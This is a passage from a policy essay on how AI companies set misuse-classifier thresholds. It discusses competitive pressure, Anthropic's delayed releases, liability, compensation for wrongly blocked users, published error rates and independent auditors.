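Customers, by contrast, push for a looser threshold. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says rivals sometimes use its strict biology safeguards as a selling point against it. A competitor's salesperson can thus draw attention to false alarms that would otherwise stay hidden. Anthropic will notice if a drug company with a large contract complains to an account manager or leaves, but probably nobody will ask why a student with a free account left.

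Competition can correct a threshold that is too strict, but it can also make it too lenient, because wrongly blocked customers can leave, while the victims of misuse are usually not customers. In the first example, a false alarm does $50 of harm. If one in 50 wrongly blocked customers now moves to a rival, and each would have brought in $2,000, a false alarm costs the company $40 instead of $1. If the company still bears $20,000 of the $100,000 harm from a miss, its threshold rises from 0.005% to 0.2%, four times what it should be. It would then answer a request with a one in 1,000 chance of being misuse, although answering carries $100 of expected harm and blocking would do only $50.

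In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that commercial competition can improve safety as well as drive a race to the bottom. He says a leading company can counteract that race by showing that responsible practices attract good staff and customers. As evidence that Anthropic is willing to give up a commercial advantage for caution, he has pointed out that it had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger cybersecurity safeguards. He thinks the delay probably lost the company much of a lead of several months.

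These are Anthropic's own examples. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company and sometimes doesn't, and that in some cases circumstances left it no choice.

In the same essay, published in November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as writing that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. He also announced a separate six-week delay to the training of Anthropic's next model.

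Biologists bore most of the burden when Fable 5 launched. The pause instead makes every customer wait for the model and also loses Anthropic revenue, so the company has a stronger reason to build a more accurate classifier quickly.

Late releases may cost Anthropic a lot in lost sales. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's remark that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He was talking about the training delay, but the point applies to late releases too. Anthropic also went public less than two weeks before he published the essay, so it now has public shareholders who may object to lost sales. Amodei doesn't say in that passage whether the classifiers miss too much misuse or block too many honest users, so outsiders can't tell which problem the company is risking sales to fix.

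### Making the decision-maker count both errors

AI companies could adopt a version of Medicare's refund rule. Anthropic could refund the charge for a blocked biology request when a developer shows that the request was harmless, and a company that wrongly closes a paid account could refund the lost time. These refunds would be fair and cheap, but they would hardly change where a company sets its threshold. The charge for one request is tiny compared with the loss from a failed job, and most people won't appeal to recover it.

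Compensating wrongly blocked users could cover the rest of the harm. In the running example, a company that paid $50 for every false alarm but still bore only $20,000 of the cost of a miss would choose a threshold of about 0.25%, five times the right threshold of 0.05%. It would choose the right threshold only if it also paid the full $100,000 for each miss. Compensating blocked users without holding the company responsible for misuse would therefore replace one distortion with another. The company would also have to investigate claims, because attackers could pose as honest users, so it would make sense to pay only for serious harm such as the wrongful closure of a business account.

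Liability for misses is hard to judge because a court sees the attack that happened and not the thousands of similar requests that led to nothing. Amodei proposes that AI companies should be responsible for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, and that obeying AI regulations should not by itself protect them. Mowshowitz agrees, but says that liability is not enough on its own. A standard of reasonable care at least lets a company defend a miss by showing that its threshold was sensible at the time. A rule that made the company pay for every miss, without compensation for false alarms, would have the same problem as Takáts's excessive fine.

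The law could also protect people who make honest mistakes, though the effect depends on which mistakes it covers. A company will report more if it can't be sued for reporting a harmless user in good faith, and less if it can't be sued for deciding in good faith not to report. If the law protected both decisions, provided that trained staff reviewed the case and recorded their reasons, reviewers could concentrate on the evidence instead of on which error is more likely to end in court. But people harmed by an honest mistake would have no remedy unless a public fund compensated them.

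Publishing error rates costs much less, but publishing only one can make matters worse. A company that publishes only how much misuse it catches has a reason to lower its threshold, and one that publishes only its false alarm rate has a reason to raise it. OpenAI has promised a report on community safety every six months from early 2027, with data on how well its safeguards work. Rijo points out that the company has not committed to particular measures. A useful report would include the number of referrals, the number the police found to be groundless, and the number of people who went on to commit violence after reviewers had decided not to refer them.

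Outside auditors could check such figures. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic has given staff from METR, SecureBio and Accenture similar access to its models to that of its own employees. Auditors with access to conversations could draw random samples of flagged and unflagged ones and publish both error rates. They would need explicit instructions to do this, because an evaluator looking for dangerous behaviour also has more to fear from a miss than from a false alarm. An auditor paid a bonus for each missed attack it found would have the same incentive as Medicare's recovery auditors, and one that depended on the company for future contracts might find too little. GAO and OIG avoid both problems, because neither earns a share of what it finds and CMS can't replace them with a friendlier auditor.
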